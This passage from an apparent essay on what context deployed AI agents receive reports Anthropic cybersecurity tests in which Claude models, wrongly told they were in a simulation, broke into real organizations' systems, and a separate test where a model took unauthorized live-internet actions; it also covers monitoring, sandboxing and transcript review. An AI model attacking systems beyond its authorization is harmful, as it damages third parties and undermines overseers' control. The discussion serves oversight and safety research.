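Anthropic's own tests provide the reverse case, in which models received false information about whether their surroundings were real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the open internet, and they broke into real organizations' systems.

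Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one model could not reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and compromised a real company's application. During part of the run, the model recognized that it was in a cloud account unconnected with the exercise and stopped its attack there. This is a single case, but it suggests that an accurate view of the situation can prevent harm encouraged by a false one.

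However, accurate information is not always enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error does not explain the actions. In all of these tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a commercial agent would do the same.

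Anthropic's remedies resemble Replit's. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists them as real-time monitoring, hardened sandboxes and stricter controls on training. All three limit or detect what a model does, whatever it believes about its surroundings.

### Why vendors supply so much

The essay *Situational Awareness is (mostly) here to stay* argues that companies will not limit what deployed models know, because a model that knows more about its environment can navigate it better. For example, a developer who has given Claude Code an entire project and its history has no reason to withdraw that access. The essay concludes that incentives overwhelmingly favour giving models as much context as possible, and that little can be done about their situational awareness outside tests.

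The evidence on instruction files weakens this argument, since more text often raised costs without improving the work. Vendors already economize by sending less text at once. Claude Code, for example, initially loads only the names of tools from connected services and fetches a full description when a task requires it. But the agent can still get the text that was left out at first.

With prompt caching, providers can store the processed opening of a prompt and reuse it when a later request begins with exactly the same text, which makes the request cheaper. A detail in that opening that varies between users or days prevents the match. For this reason, OpenClaw's documentation at one point listed the time zone as the only time information in the prompt, and the agent had to get the exact time from a tool. A later copy also lists the local date, placed after the reusable part so that the saving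 remains.

The essay allows exceptions for cases where someone wants to restrict information, such as blind reviews. The billing company might ask a second agent to check the invoice repair without showing it who wrote the repair or how the author justified it. A reviewer that has read a confident explanation may search less carefully for mistakes. Withholding this information can therefore improve the review, which gives the company a commercial reason to do so.

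Confidentiality is another exception, though the essay does not discuss it. A hospital or a bank may lose more from a leak than it gains from a slightly better answer, and its lawyers will push to tell the agent less. But this applies mainly to personal and secret data. Few customers have a similar reason to hide the date, the operating system or the fact that a job is real, which are the details that matter most for making tests predict how an agent behaves in deployment.

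### Withholding facts and misleading the model

Anthropic has made a commitment that seems to count against withholding. In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company wants its general-access models to behave, Anthropic promises to "tell Claude the things it needs to know about its situation". The document also lists limited knowledge of their deployment context as one cause of unsafe behaviour in AI models.

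The promise covers only what Claude needs to know, so Anthropic can keep it and still withhold information Claude doesn't need. It also binds only Anthropic, so a company that leaves its name out of a system prompt does not break it. The harder question is who decides what the model needs to know. A reviewer's absence at weekends is irrelevant to an invoice repair, but it might reasonably matter to an agent about to make a risky change, because nobody would catch an error.

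Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic cares about being honest with Claude but has to weigh this against the need to test it in artificial scenarios when the real situation would be dangerous or infeasible. They have not settled how to balance the two, and say only that they hope to help Claude trust the company "when it counts".

Withholding a fact is easier to justify than stating a false one, because an agent that has no information about a database can still ask or take precautions. If it believes a live database is a copy, it has no reason to do either. Also, if developers often tell models that real systems are simulations, or the reverse, a model has good reason to doubt later statements of this kind, including true warnings.

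Defaults can also mislead an agent by accident. Claude Code's standard prompt is written for work that involves a person, yet Anthropic considers it suitable for some unattended jobs, such as automatic code reviews. An agent in one of those jobs may behave as if someone were watching. That could make it more careful, or it could make it less careful because it might expect that person to catch its mistakes.

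A company could avoid deceiving the agent by saying openly that it is withholding information. It might write in the billing agent's prompt that it does not reveal whether databases are live, and that the agent should treat them all as live. This is consistent with the constitution, which advises Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and calls it prudent to act as if the consequences may be real. The company would have to include the same notice in its tests. The agent would probably work more slowly in both testing and deployment, because it would ask permission for harmless changes. The notice might also lead the agent to reason about why the company withholds the information, an effect nobody seems to have measured.

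### What reviewers still need to see

People who check an agent's work need the facts the agent did not get. If a filter replaces the name of a live database with "[DATABASE1]", a reviewer who sees only the filtered record cannot tell whether a deletion was harmless. The company therefore has to keep the original values, the filtered version and a list that connects them, all where the agent cannot read them.

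Reviewers also need to see exactly what the agent received. With the Agent SDK, the messages that a company's software receives do not include the reminders that Claude Code inserts into the conversation, such as the contents of instruction files. To see those, the company has to log the raw requests to the model or route them through a server that records them. Otherwise, it could believe it had hidden a fact that Claude Code was still giving the agent.

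Finding security incidents can depend on having complete records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three cases found in a review of about 141,000 transcripts. The review missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and in August staff found a fourth case there. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no other case as serious. Anthropic could not have done that search if a filter had replaced the addresses in the only stored copy.

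Complete records are themselves a privacy risk, so the need for them conflicts with the advice to delete data quickly. The fourth incident happened in January, so a company that deleted everything after 30 days would have found no record of it in August. Webber accepts longer storage if the company documents a legal justification and a fixed period. The billing company could keep full records of jobs in which the agent changed something outside its own folder and delete the rest sooner.
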